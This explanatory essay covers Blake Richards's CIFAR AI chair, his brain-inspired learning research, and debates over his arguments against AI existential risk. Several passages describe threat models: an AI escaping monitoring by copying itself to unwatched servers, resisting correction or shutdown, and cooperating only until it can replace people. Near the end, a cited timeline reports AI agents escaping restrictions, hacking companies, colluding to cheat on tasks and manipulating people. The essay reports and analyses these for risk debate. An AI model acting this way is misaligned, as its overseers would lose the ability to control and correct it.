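# Blake Richards's Canada CIFAR AI Chair and Skepticism About AI Existential Risk

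## What the chair is and what it funds

Blake Richards is an associate professor at McGill University in Montreal, with posts in computer science and neurology. The Richards laboratory works in neuro-AI, which uses AI to understand brains and knowledge of brains to improve AI. Richards also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a renewable five-year research award that the Canadian government pays for. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity, runs the awards. The chair belongs to Mila, the Montreal AI institute where Richards is a core faculty member.

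Richards is publicly skeptical about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Such scenarios often involve a superintelligence, an AI that is better than humans at almost any cognitive task. Richards argued against the extinction scenario in a 2022 interview and then, with three co-authors, in a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*.

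Canada CIFAR AI Chairs fund AI research in general and are not grants to study or debunk AI risk. Their holders disagree about how dangerous AI is. Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila and has given a TED talk on the catastrophic risks of AI, also holds one.

### How a researcher gets a chair

The chairs are the largest part of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which the federal government announced in its 2017 budget. The strategy also supports three national AI institutes: Mila, Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto. According to CIFAR's 2018 web page *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, every nomination must come from one of these institutes. A university with a candidate in mind contacts CIFAR, which puts it in touch with the right institute. Nominees must be leaders in AI research or, if early in their careers, show the potential to become leaders, and their research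 must fit the institute's priorities. The criteria do not include their opinions about where AI is heading. CIFAR then approves the nomination.

A term lasts five years, after which CIFAR can renew it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department behind the strategy, has evaluated the program twice. Its first evaluation, ISED (2022), is the best public account of where the money goes. Chairholders may spend the money on graduate students, a supplement to their own salary, administration, and minor hardware and equipment. Evaluators reviewed one institute's spending from January 2019 to March 2021 and found that 42% went to graduate students' salaries and training and 40% to the salary supplement. They did not name the institute, so Mila's split may differ. Still, a program meant to stop professors from leaving for better-paid jobs would probably spend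 much of its money on their pay.

Beyond that, the chair mostly gives researchers more time. In *Strengthening Canada's AI talent ecosystem* (Brooks, 2025), Csaba Szepesvari, a chairholder at the University of Alberta, said the chair had paid for a larger group and more postdoctoral researchers, and had let students do less teaching to support themselves. Rupam Mahmood, at the same university, pointed to a *Nature* paper on why neural networks lose the ability to keep learning. The paper took four years, longer than short-term grants tend to allow.

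It is harder to say how much of this research would have happened anyway. In a survey for ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), 42% of responding chairholders said that their research would not have occurred without CIFAR's money, and 85% valued the freedom to recruit researchers and students. Grant recipients have an incentive to call their funding essential, so the 42% is probably too high. In the earlier survey, 43 of 51 chairholders also had public funding from Canada's three main research councils.

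### What the program costs

The first phase of the strategy, from 2017 to 2022, had $125 million in funding (all sums are in Canadian dollars). Galang (2019) reported in *CIFAR expands AI research chairs, announces new research programs* that $86.5 million of this, about 69%, was for the chairs.

The second phase runs from 2021 to 2031 and has $443.8 million. It funds the chairs, computing capacity and technical standards, and includes $125 million for turning AI research into products. *CIFAR names 8 new research chairs under renewed Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* (Hemmadi, 2023) reports that $162.2 million is for attracting and keeping academics. *CIFAR announces plans for second phase of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Sandusky, 2022) puts CIFAR's share at up to $208 million, including $48 million for its long-standing research programs, which are separate from the chairs.

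In May 2026 CIFAR committed the last $24 million of the $162.2 million to 42 chairs, bringing the total to 143, according to *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors* (Hemmadi, 2026). *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026) lists all 42 names, of which 22 are new chairs and 20 are renewals. Richards is not among them, as expected, since his chair was renewed two years earlier.

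CIFAR's page about the program gives no amount per chair, and no published figure for Richards's award has turned up. Dividing $24 million by 42 gives an average of about $571,000 per chair, or about $114,000 a year over five years. Dividing the first-phase budget by the 105 chairs active in March 2021 gives about $824,000 each. Education News Canada (2025) reported that Amii's plan for the University of Alberta provided $30 million over five years for 20 new chairs. That is $1.5 million each, though it may include recruitment money beyond the CIFAR award. It seems safe to guess that a typical chair receives several hundred thousand dollars per term, but these averages don't establish how much Richards received.

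For a while it was unclear whether the program had a future. CIFAR and the institutes had asked Ottawa in July 2025 for another $186 million, to extend the chairs to 2036, and the government did not immediately agree. The answer came in June 2026 with a new federal strategy, *AI for All*. The government will raise the number of chairs from 143 to nearly 200, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. In McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, the promise is roughly 70 more appointments, which would make about 213 if every current chairholder stayed. Perhaps the lower total allows for some chairs to lapse, but neither account explains the difference. (The same strategy has a separate $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute.)

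### Richards's appointments

CIFAR's profile of Blake Richards dates his chair to 2019 and its renewal to 2024, while Mila's profile dates the chair to 2018. CIFAR's start date seems more likely, if only because a five-year term that began in 2019 would come up for renewal in 2024. The 2018 date may refer to an earlier stage of the award, such as the nomination, but that is a guess. CIFAR has not published an end date for the second term, but if it also lasts five years, it will run to about 2029.

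When the chair began, Richards ran a laboratory at the University of Toronto Scarborough and was about to move to McGill in August 2019. Richards told Davidson (2019), in *Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*, that keeping the laboratory running had once required applying for 23 grants in three years. The chair allowed Richards to do less administration and more research, and provided money for younger researchers. Richards also called it humbling to join a group "traditionally reserved for computer scientists".

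CIFAR also supports Richards through a fellowship that is easy to confuse with the chair. The fellowship is in Learning in Machines & Brains, one of CIFAR's own research programs, which brings together researchers from different disciplines and countries.

Richards now also works for Google. Google Research's *Blake Richards* describes him as a research scientist on the Paradigms of Intelligence team who works part-time at McGill. Mila gives his Google title as Research Scientist Manager. The team does basic research on subjects such as the foundations of neural computing and artificial life. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, founded the team, according to his profile, Google Research's *Blaise Aguera y Arcas*. He is also one of Richards's three co-authors on the *Noema* essay.

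Richards appears to have joined Google around September 2025, about two years after the essay. The evidence for the date is thin. In the social media feed of Sirbu (2025), a student, congratulations to a supervisor on joining the team appear just below a post from September 30 of that year. Richards did not work for Google when the essay came out, although Agüera y Arcas did. Readers may want to know that anything Richards has said about AI risk since late 2025 comes from a Google employee.

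CIFAR's page about the program has no rule on whether chairholders may also work for a company, and no such rule has turned up elsewhere, but the practice is common and looks deliberate. From the start, CIFAR wanted chairholders to have the freedom to "interact with industry", and people who spoke to ISED's evaluators named joint positions with companies as one of the program's attractions. CIFAR's list of chairholders includes people with affiliations at DeepMind, NVIDIA, Anthropic, Cohere and Microsoft. Richards's entry gives only McGill and Mila, so the list may be out of date. It is unclear whether the award shrinks when a chairholder goes part-time at the university.

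### The research

The laboratory's working assumption is that some principles of intelligence hold for any agent, natural or artificial. Richards compared them, in Davidson's 2019 profile, to aerodynamics, whose laws apply to airplanes, cars, cheetahs and dogs alike. (There is no contradiction between this and Richards's doubt that "artificial general intelligence" names one measurable thing. Aerodynamics covers everything that moves through air without ranking it all on a single scale.)

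Richards looks for such principles in learning, where the central puzzle is credit assignment, which means working out which connections or actions deserve credit or blame for an outcome. Suppose a network with a million connections labels a photograph of a cat "dog". Some connections pushed toward the wrong answer and others pushed against it. To improve, the network has to change the right ones in the right direction. Artificial networks do this with an algorithm called backpropagation, which measures the error at the output, then works backward layer by layer, calculating how much the error would change if each connection were slightly stronger or weaker. Each connection then shifts a little in the direction that reduces the error.

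Whether brains can do anything similar is a hard question. A synapse, the connection between two neurons, has access only to what happens near it. But in backpropagation, the right change to an early connection depends on the strength of all the connections between it and the output.

"A deep learning framework for neuroscience", which Richards, Timothy Lillicrap and many colleagues, including Bengio, published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2019, sets out the program for attacking this problem. It proposes describing a brain circuit as engineers describe an artificial network, by its objective function, learning rule and architecture. The objective function is the quantity that the system improves as it learns. The learning rule determines how each connection changes to improve that quantity, which is where credit assignment arises. The architecture is the layout of the units and the routes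 that signals can take between them. Engineers choose these three, and training then determines what each unit responds to. On this view, neuroscientists may make more progress by looking for the brain's objectives, learning rules and architecture than by cataloging what every neuron does.

In a 2021 paper in *Nature Neuroscience*, Alexandre Payeur, Jordan Guerguiev and colleagues, including Richards, proposed a learning rule based on bursts, which are quick volleys of spikes from a single neuron. The rule relies on the shape of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. Their basal branches, close to the cell body, receive signals on the way up from the senses. Their apical branches, which reach toward the surface of the brain, receive feedback from higher areas, and strong feedback makes the cell more likely to fire a burst than a single spike. Under the rule, a synapse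 grows stronger when the receiving cell bursts more often than its recent average, and weaker when it bursts less often. This lets higher areas steer learning in lower ones without interrupting the signals that travel upward. In simulations, networks with this rule learned tasks that need several layers. The rule is therefore a possible solution for the brain, but it would take experiments on living tissue to find out whether the brain uses it.

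Later models from the laboratory give the apical branches a larger role. One has separate apical and basal compartments and interprets images when either the picture or its context can be misleading. It did better than versions without the apical compartment when the context contradicted the sensory input. Another adds feedback from higher to lower layers in a network that processes sight and sound together. When the researchers arranged the layers as in the human brain, the network relied slightly more on vision than on sound, as people do, without performing worse. Another project models psychedelic drugs. The researchers trained networks in alternating "wake" and "sleep" phases, then pushed them partway into the sleep phase while they were still receiving input. The networks produced something like hallucinations and their connections became much more plastic, which gives experimenters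 predictions to test.

The other main line of work is decoding, which means inferring what an animal is doing or seeing from its recorded brain activity. Every recording picks up a different set of neurons, so a decoder built for one animal does not automatically work on the next. In "A unified, scalable framework for neural population decoding", which CIFAR dates to 2024, Mehdi Azabou, Richards and colleagues set out to build a single model that could learn from many recordings at once, much as a language model learns from many texts.

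In a follow-up, Azabou, Richards and others trained one transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on the Allen Institute's entire Brain Observatory dataset. The dataset contains recordings of more than 100,000 neurons in six areas of the mouse brain, made as the mice watched various visual stimuli. Pooling the data improved performance on several decoding tasks, and what the model learned carried over between brain regions and cell types. Its internal representations also clearly separated regions and cell types, although it wasn't given those labels.

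BrainWideBench, a more recent project, had less encouraging results. It tests how well such models transfer from one animal to another, using recordings from 276 brain regions in 139 mice that were making decisions about what they saw. Models trained first on many animals did better than models trained on a single session, but how much better depended heavily on how closely the initial training matched the final task. No method did well across all three groups of tests (decoding behavior, predicting neural activity and recovering anatomy), so a general-purpose model of even the mouse brain is still some way off.

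CIFAR's records do not show which of these papers the chair paid for. Its profile of Richards lists the 2019 framework and the 2024 decoding model as relevant publications, but it also lists a paper from 2018, before the chair officially started. Richards has also had other funding, including awards from Canada's natural sciences research council, and papers with dozens of authors draw on many budgets.

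Richards has worked on a wider range of subjects since moving to Google. Richards co-authored a 2026 paper in *Current Biology* on what the brain could teach engineers about saving energy. Another paper, written with Agüera y Arcas and others, is closer to AI safety than most of Richards's work. It studies AI agents in simple social dilemmas, where each agent gains by letting the other down but both do better if they cooperate. Standard game theory predicts that rational players will betray each other, but the agents in the study settled into stable cooperation. The paper's explanation is that each agent treats its own choice as linked to the choices of others. If the other agent seems to think the way it does, its own decision to cooperate is evidence that the other will cooperate too.

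## Whether general intelligence and runaway self-improvement make sense

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI as broadly capable as a person. Many accounts of how AI could become dangerous start with AGI and add recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one until the result far exceeds human abilities. Richards doubts both ideas and explained why to Michaël Trazzi on the podcast *The Inside View* in 2022.

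### The argument from specialization

The "no free lunch" theorem states that no learning algorithm outperforms all others on every task. Richards argued from this that no AI can be good at everything, and that useful systems will specialize. Designers eventually have to choose which tasks a system should do well, so the likely outcome is one AI for scientific discovery, another for controlling robots and another for conversation.

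Models at the time seemed to support this view. Language models transferred well to other language tasks but much less reliably to unrelated ones. Richards also cited Gato, a DeepMind model that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. Richards interpreted the data as showing that training on related tasks still prepared Gato for a new task better than training on everything.

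Richards then applied this to self-improvement. An AI that is excellent at writing code might write an AI that codes even better, but Richards saw no reason why the new system would also be better at protein folding or causal reasoning. The first AI might also write separate AIs that are good at other things. AI could therefore keep helping people to build better AI without any one system becoming better at everything. For the same reason, Richards doubted that a coding AI would be much good at manipulating people or evading their control.

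The argument's weak point is the step from specialization to "no runaway", because a feedback loop needs improvement in only one skill, building AI. If each AI programmer builds a better AI programmer, and these programmers also build better AI scientists and engineers, then abilities rise in every field even though no single system has all of them. Richards accepted most parts of this scenario. Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on other factors, such as how quickly good ideas become harder to find and whether there are enough chips to test them.

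### What the no free lunch theorem proves

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, set out a simple version of the theorem in which each of a finite set of possible inputs has a true label of 0 or 1. A learner sees the correct labels of some inputs and predicts the rest, and its error is the share of unseen inputs it gets wrong. If every possible labeling is equally likely and at least one input remains unseen, every learner has an expected error of exactly 1/2.

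A tiny case shows why. Two yes-or-no features give four possible inputs, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and sixteen ways to label them. Suppose that a learner sees the first three inputs, with labels 0, 1 and 1. Only two of the sixteen labelings fit:

| Input | Has the learner seen it? | Rule A: at least one feature is 1 | Rule B: exactly one feature is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
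| 10 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | No | 1 | 0 |

A learner that guesses 1 for the last input is right under rule A and wrong under rule B, and a learner that guesses 0 has the opposite result, so the average error is 1/2 for both. The three seen inputs have eight possible sets of labels, and under each set the fourth label can still be 0 or 1. Any learner is therefore right about the fourth input in eight of the sixteen possible labelings and wrong in the other eight.

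With two unseen inputs, four labelings would remain. Every learner would get both right under one labeling, one right under two, and both wrong under the fourth, so its average accuracy would again be 1/2.

This result depends entirely on the assumption that every labeling is equally likely. The next label is then a coin toss, however much data the learner has seen. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, drawing on earlier critics, this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Absurd methods then do as well as sensible ones, and David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, gives an example in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). Scientists often choose between prediction methods by checking which does best on data they have held back, but averaged over all labelings, choosing the method that does worst on those data works equally well.

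Wolpert uses this uniform lottery as a mathematical tool to show that an algorithm's success depends on how well it fits the problems it is given. He does not claim that real problems are drawn this way. Pointing out that the real world has regularities doesn't show which algorithm will exploit them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also defend a weaker result that needs no lottery. For any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well, so every such learner needs a bias toward some patterns over others.

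The no free lunch theorem is a real constraint, but it doesn't favor narrow AI. A learner with a bias toward the regularities of our world could do well on every task people care about and do badly only on random labelings that nobody will ever need. Richards's remark that a jack of all trades would be mediocre at everything holds for an average over all conceivable tasks, but it need not hold for chemistry, law and programming. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes this further in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* (Byrnes, 2022). Byrnes imagines one AI that does the work of every human researcher in every field, a thousand times faster, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

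Richards acknowledged this limit in the interview, telling Trazzi that the proof covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones, and that there is no such proof for the tasks people want done. Richards also conceded that humans show human-level generality is possible, and that an AI might be somewhat more general still. That leaves Richards's intuition that no single system will fold proteins, manage traffic, invent materials and chat about a grandmother's visit. Gato supports this intuition only weakly. One would expect more relevant data to help more when the amount of training is fixed, and a larger model might still learn everything.

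### Byrnes on systems that build their own tools

In *Response to Blake Richards* (Byrnes, 2022), Byrnes agrees with nearly everything Richards said about scale but disagrees with him about generality. Byrnes objects that Richards pictures an AI as a finished tool that either can or can't fold proteins. He thinks of it as more like a competent person with a new assignment. If asked to fold proteins, the AI would download AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. If AlphaFold didn't exist, it would read the textbooks and try to invent it.

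Byrnes imagines giving the mathematician John von Neumann, as a young adult, thirty years, the relevant scientific literature, a computing cluster and money to hire people. Von Neumann might build a protein-folding system or, given the same time for a different project, a robot traffic guard or a factory for new materials. Folding proteins and directing traffic have almost nothing in common, but working out what kind of system could do either job, and then building it, takes similar skills. An AI with those skills could also copy itself, so that one copy runs simulations while another hires staff.

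A society is good at many things because its specialists call on each other, and Richards had wondered whether a group of AIs organized like that would really count as an AGI. Byrnes says it would, and that seems the right answer for judging risk. If an AI can find or build a specialist whenever it needs one, it matters little whether the expertise is stored in the same network. The example of von Neumann shows only that a physical system can have this kind of generality, so it doesn't establish how soon anyone could build such an AI.

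In the comments on the post, Byrnes predicted that language models would be moderately useful, like Zoom and GitHub, unless programmers found a way to turn them into something more like an agent with von Neumann's abilities. This prediction has held up badly, and programmers have since gone a long way toward building such agents from language models.

Byrnes also argues that if Richards's own research on how brains learn succeeds, other people could use the brain's learning algorithms to build AI with human-level abilities, but those algorithms would not give the AI human goals. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learns to win at chess when it is rewarded for winning, and the same algorithm would learn to lose if it were rewarded for losing. Byrnes argues that more than 90% of the human brain by volume is devoted to learning, while innate drives come mainly from circuits in the hypothalamus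 and brainstem. Those drives help produce friendship, envy and a sense of justice, and nobody knows how to write them in code.

Byrnes therefore urged Richards to study the brain's drives as well as how it learns. Richards's largest recent project has a different focus. Grabina (2026), in *Blake Richards wins Schmidt Sciences Polymaths Award*, reports a prize of up to $2.5 million over five years for AI models of what is distinctive about each person's mind. None of this shows that a brain-like AI would have harmful goals, but knowing how a brain learns would not be enough to give an AI good ones.

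### Shah on danger without a runaway

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, accepted more of Richards's premises. In an online discussion of the interview, he mostly agreed that making an AI better at coding would not necessarily make it better at anything else. But he objected that the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on runaway self-improvement. It is enough that AI systems eventually become much more capable than humanity, which could happen through years of ordinary progress.

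Shah also described the feedback loop in a way that avoids Richards's objection. More ideas lead to more output, more output pays for more "people" (including AI workers), and more people have more ideas. This could happen with a workforce of specialists.

Shah thought it plausible that the first strong coding AIs would be poor at manipulation, but they might not need it. A coding AI could break into servers that nobody watches closely, run copies of itself there and use the time to plan. It would have to know that people would object and that they were monitoring its original server, but this takes far less social skill than persuading people to release it. Shah's scenario assumes that the AI has a goal people would want to stop it from pursuing, which is a separate question from whether it is able to escape. Still, if Shah is right, whether runaway self-improvement is possible mostly affects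 how much warning people would get.

### What changed in 2023

About sixteen months after talking to Trazzi, Richards sounded less committed to specialization. In a 2023 interview with Jon Krohn, Super Data Science Podcast's *Universal Principles of Intelligence (Across Humans and Machines)*, he defined intelligence as the ability to adhere to a norm, meaning any standard of what is desired and undesired. For a system that sorts photographs, the norm might be to put each picture in the correct category. AI as a field is about norms that people can follow, such as reaching goals, making plans and doing what a teammate asks.

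Richards said that because there are many norms, there are many kinds of intelligence, and no single quantity called AGI to measure. Researchers can only run a large number of tests and see how many a system does well on. This is a reasonable objection to treating intelligence like height, but a weaker objection to worrying about AI, because a system could outperform people by a great many standards at once even if no single scale combined them. The definition also doesn't require the norm to be good, so a system could be highly intelligent at following a terrible one, which is close to Byrnes's point about goals.

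Richards's forecast changed more than the terminology did. In 2022 Richards expected different systems for different domains, but by 2023 expected single systems that would be good at most things people tend to measure one another on. The forecast changed because models had improved on a broad range of tests, and Richards attributed much of this improvement to data and size. Large language models still lacked episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own life, and would need something like it to match people on as wide a range of tasks. Richards read out a favorite passage by the novelist Robert Heinlein that ends with "Specialization is for insects", and said that generality is what makes humans intelligent.

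Richards had only partly reversed position. In 2022 Richards had already accepted that AI could be as general as a human, and in 2023 still rejected AGI as a unitary idea. But the claim that a good programmer need not be good at much else had lost most of its support. When Krohn asked why fears of extinction were overdone, Richards instead argued that a truly intelligent AI would cooperate with humans.

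### How the 2022 predictions have fared

The specialization argument still has prominent defenders. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer whose view of AGI Richards endorsed in 2022, co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). The paper rejects AGI as a goal and proposes an AI that can learn to exceed humans at any important task they do. This AI sounds like a specialist only because it has to learn each task. An AI that can become superhuman at any important task on demand is very close to the one Byrnes described.

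In a separate argument about language models, LeCun said that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence and that AI needs to learn from the real world (Fortune, 2026). Adam Brown of DeepMind replied in a debate that scaling up simple next-word prediction produces emergent complexity, which people perceive as understanding (The Decoder).

The record since 2022 supports the idea that one AI system can have broad abilities. By late 2026 the same general-purpose model can write software, prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and hold a conversation about someone's family. It can also complete some paid freelance projects as well as a professional would, though it still fails at most of them. In an article for the University of California, Johnson reports that a group of researchers concluded that current language models have general intelligence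 insofar as individual humans do. They argue that since nobody demands perfection or universal mastery of a person, it makes little sense to demand it of a machine.

So Richards's expectation of separate systems for separate domains looks mostly wrong for work done on a computer. A narrower version may still be right, because developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, code and mathematics together, so their breadth does not prove that practice at coding alone makes an AI good at other things. This hardly matters for risk, since a coding AI that has also absorbed much of what people have written about themselves is not the socially ignorant programmer of the 2022 argument, even if that doesn't make it a master manipulator.

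AI now also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. That fits the steady improvement Richards accepted in 2022, but it doesn't yet settle whether runaway self-improvement will follow. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, estimates that AI could fully automate AI research by 2030 or 2031, and that the feedback could then pack four or five years of progress into one. One reason is that results in AI research are comparatively easy to check, which makes the work easier to automate. His forecast could be wrong about the bottlenecks, but it doesn't depend on the all-round improvement in each new system that Richards found implausible.

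Richards's claims about scale have held up better. In 2022 he said that scale would not be enough without careful choices of data and architecture, and pointed out that recent successes had relied on inventions such as the transformer. Developers have since made models much larger, but they have also added new methods, including reinforcement learning that rewards models for solving problems step by step.

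Richards also told Trazzi that he would change his mind and accept that scale might be all you need if developers increased scale alone, without changing the architecture or how they feed in data, and nobody could then find weird behavior however hard they tried. Current models don't pass this test, because their developers changed more than scale and people who look for odd failures still find them. But the test is about whether scale is sufficient. Failing it is only weak evidence that AI is safe, since a model can make a ridiculous mistake on one task and still outperform experts on another.

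## Whether AI could cause human extinction

Even if superintelligence is possible, Richards thinks it would be very unlikely to kill everyone. He argued this in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which *Noema* published in July 2023. His co-authors were Agüera y Arcas of Google and two researchers at the Université de Montréal and Mila, the mathematician Guillaume Lajoie and the computer scientist Dhanya Sridhar, who also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair.

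Richards and his co-authors were answering a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published on May 30, 2023. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) describes as the three most cited living AI scientists. Bensinger and his co-authors go much further than the statement and expect humanity to die out if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods.

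### What the essay claims

Richards and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely but not impossible. They also accept that AI could play a part in millions of deaths, through misuse or through a flawed system in the wrong place, such as in control of nuclear weapons. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence does not decide which species survives.
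2. When one species wipes out another, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the environment.
3. AI as it stands does none of these things to people.
4. AI depends on people for energy, chips and maintenance, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep them alive.
5. AI could become independent of people, or get the weapons to kill them, only by passing checkpoints at which people could step in.

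Much of this describes AI as it was in 2023. Only the point about checkpoints is very relevant once AI has changed, so the argument depends more on that point than on the biology.

The argument also addresses only part of the Center for AI Safety's concern. The center's statement covers extinction from AI by any means, including people using AI to kill. Swoboda, Uuk and other philosophers and social scientists discuss the essay in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) and treat misuse and accidents as a separate path to extinction. They mention researchers who had a drug-discovery AI generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known ones. Richards and his co-authors call mass death from misuse a real possibility, but they don't explain why it would stop short of extinction.

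### What past extinctions show

In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, land plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Richards and colleagues point out that this may have helped cause a mass extinction in which three-quarters of all species died out, including many that were presumably more intelligent than plants. So a species can destroy more intelligent ones. But this doesn't show that intelligence is no advantage, just as a slower car winning a race because the faster one broke down doesn't show that speed is no advantage.

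Humans are a counterexample. A rhinoceros is far stronger than a person, but people can track it, shoot it from a distance and sell its horn on another continent. They have brought some rhinos close to extinction without bearing them any ill will. The essay acknowledges extinctions caused by humans, but adds that its authors know of no other species that has wiped out a less intelligent one. This may mean that intelligence rarely matters, or that small differences in intelligence rarely matter but large ones do, since only humans have had a large one.

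Another reason the plants are an awkward example is that they changed the atmosphere as a side effect of growing, not by fighting anybody for dominance. Many people who worry about AI have this kind of harm in mind, where an AI makes the world unlivable while pursuing an unrelated aim.

The list of three routes also looks incomplete because it leaves out disease. In recent decades, a fungal infection has apparently wiped out dozens of species of frogs and other amphibians without competing with them for food or changing their climate. If infection counts as a kind of hunting, an engineered virus would count too. Richards and his coauthors already stretch the category to include weapons of mass destruction. Under a narrow definition of hunting, AI might kill in a way that isn't on the list, and under a broad one, it could hunt people if it got hold of such weapons.

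### Why Richards expects cooperation

Richards explained the biological argument more fully on the Super Data Science Podcast in November 2023. He thinks that many computer scientists misunderstand natural selection, and so assume that an AI that wants to survive and reproduce will try to dominate everyone else. Natural selection mostly favors finding a niche that complements what other species do. Two species compete for dominance only if they occupy the same niche, for example when an invasive species arrives.

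On this view, AI and humans have complementary niches. Humans generate the electricity, mine the raw materials and make the chips, so an AI that wanted to survive would protect humans "above all". Richards thought it was stupid of humans to wipe out other species, because doing so endangers humans too. The possibility of superintelligence therefore made him more confident that AI would cooperate. He was more afraid of dumb AI, like the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which ends the world by following a simple rule.

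The usual argument that AI could go rogue, as Swoboda and colleagues set it out, doesn't rely on natural selection, though. It starts from the difficulty of specifying exactly what we want. King Midas, for example, wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food did too. Whatever goal an AI ends up with, staying switched on, acquiring resources and preventing anyone from changing the goal will help it reach that goal. If people notice that the goal is wrong and try to correct it, the AI has a reason to resist. If it has become far more capable than they are, it will probably succeed.

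Both arguments assume that a capable AI would protect its own existence, but they differ on what it would do as a result. An AI that needs people to run power stations has a reason to keep them alive, but also a reason to stop depending on them, because they could cut its power. Its best plan is then to cooperate until it can replace people safely and without giving up too much. People bred huge numbers of horses when they needed them for transport and farming, and kept far fewer once they had engines. People still keep some horses partly because they like them, but nobody knows how to make sure that an AI would like people.

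The niches also overlap more than Richards suggested when he said that AI doesn't seek the same energy inputs as humans. Data centers use the same power grids as homes and hospitals, and a solar farm can take up land that would otherwise grow food, though for now people decide how to allocate the power and land.

Even while AI depends on people, this may not protect all of them, because an AI that needs human workers doesn't need eight billion or need them to be free. The essay is only about extinction, but permanent subjugation would also be an existential disaster. Richards called that unlikely as well on the podcast. An AI could also fall somewhere between the doomsday machine and the wise superintelligence. It might be clever enough to design a pathogen and still misjudge its own interests, or not care whether it survives.

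### How much AI still needs people

Richards and colleagues listed what would have to run without people before a superintelligence might consider humans superfluous. The list includes mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data center construction, the laying of internet cables and all the logistics in between. They expected robotics to progress much more slowly than AI, because software can be copied almost instantly and improved automatically.

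Three years later, that looks right. Some mines have driverless trucks and many warehouses use robots, but people still build, supply and repair almost everything on the list. AI has improved most at work done on a computer. It is therefore hard to see how an AI could kill everyone today and keep itself running for long.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would probably find ways to acquire resources without human help, such as trading on financial markets, manipulating public opinion and breaking into computer systems. These would bring it money and influence, which it could use to get humans to do physical work. But none of these methods would give it a chip factory that runs without people. The essay has the better argument here, because a superintelligence would still need machinery even if it were better than humans at every cognitive task.

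How long AI will depend on people is uncertain. Most of the world's economy produces things for people, and an AI would not need to replace all of that. It would need enough power, spare chips and robots to maintain itself and expand, and nobody knows how small such an operation could be. AI could also become independent sooner by helping to design better robots.

The essay treats data centers as another checkpoint because they "do not build themselves". People still approve and build them, but this hasn't slowed construction much. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews complaints about the AI company Anthropic from Nathan Calvin, who works on AI safety. One concerns deals for $500 billion worth of computing power. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, regards these deals as ordinary business. People who see an expansion of this size as ordinary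 are unlikely to treat it as a moment to reconsider.

### Weapons and hacking

Richards and his co-authors wrote that if governments were building autonomous systems capable of mass destruction, we should do everything we could to stop them. On the Super Data Science Podcast, Richards sounded less sure that anyone would succeed in stopping them. Krohn, the host, said that jamming makes it harder to control drones from far away, which gives armies in Ukraine and elsewhere a reason to let software decide when to fire. Richards agreed, and expected rivalry between countries to make the problem worse. This part of the subject worried him most. He wanted AI only to supplement human decisions in war, but doubted that this rule would hold.

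So Richards expected armies to pass a checkpoint that everyone could see. Armies have since used drones that can complete an attack after losing contact with their operators. This is a much smaller step than letting an AI launch nuclear weapons, which no government has announced it will do. But the pressure Krohn described, to act faster than the enemy and without a vulnerable radio link, exists for larger weapons too.

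The essay barely covers hacking as a way for AI to gain power, an omission that matters more now than it did in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could break into dangerous facilities without waiting for people to grant it access.

AI systems much weaker than a superintelligence have already broken into computer systems. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) give a timeline in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an update to Yudkowsky and Soares's book against building superintelligence. By their account, AI agents at OpenAI began escaping their restrictions in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and started hacking other companies in July. The agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. They also describe a similar incident at Anthropic, in which an AI manipulated people.

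None of this comes close to extinction. The systems that launch nuclear weapons are mostly cut off from the internet, and an AI on a stolen server still needs someone to keep the power on. The incidents also fit part of what Richards predicted on the podcast, that misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers didn't intend) might well do unexpected things with very negative consequences before long. But the incidents count against the idea that AI will have only the access that people choose to give it.

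### Whether people would notice a checkpoint

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the checkpoint argument from the essay and from similar remarks by Steven Pinker and Eric Schmidt. They list five points at which people could intervene, by declining to build superintelligence, keeping control of the resources it needs, stopping short of automating the whole economy, denying the AI access to weapons of mass destruction, or shutting it down.

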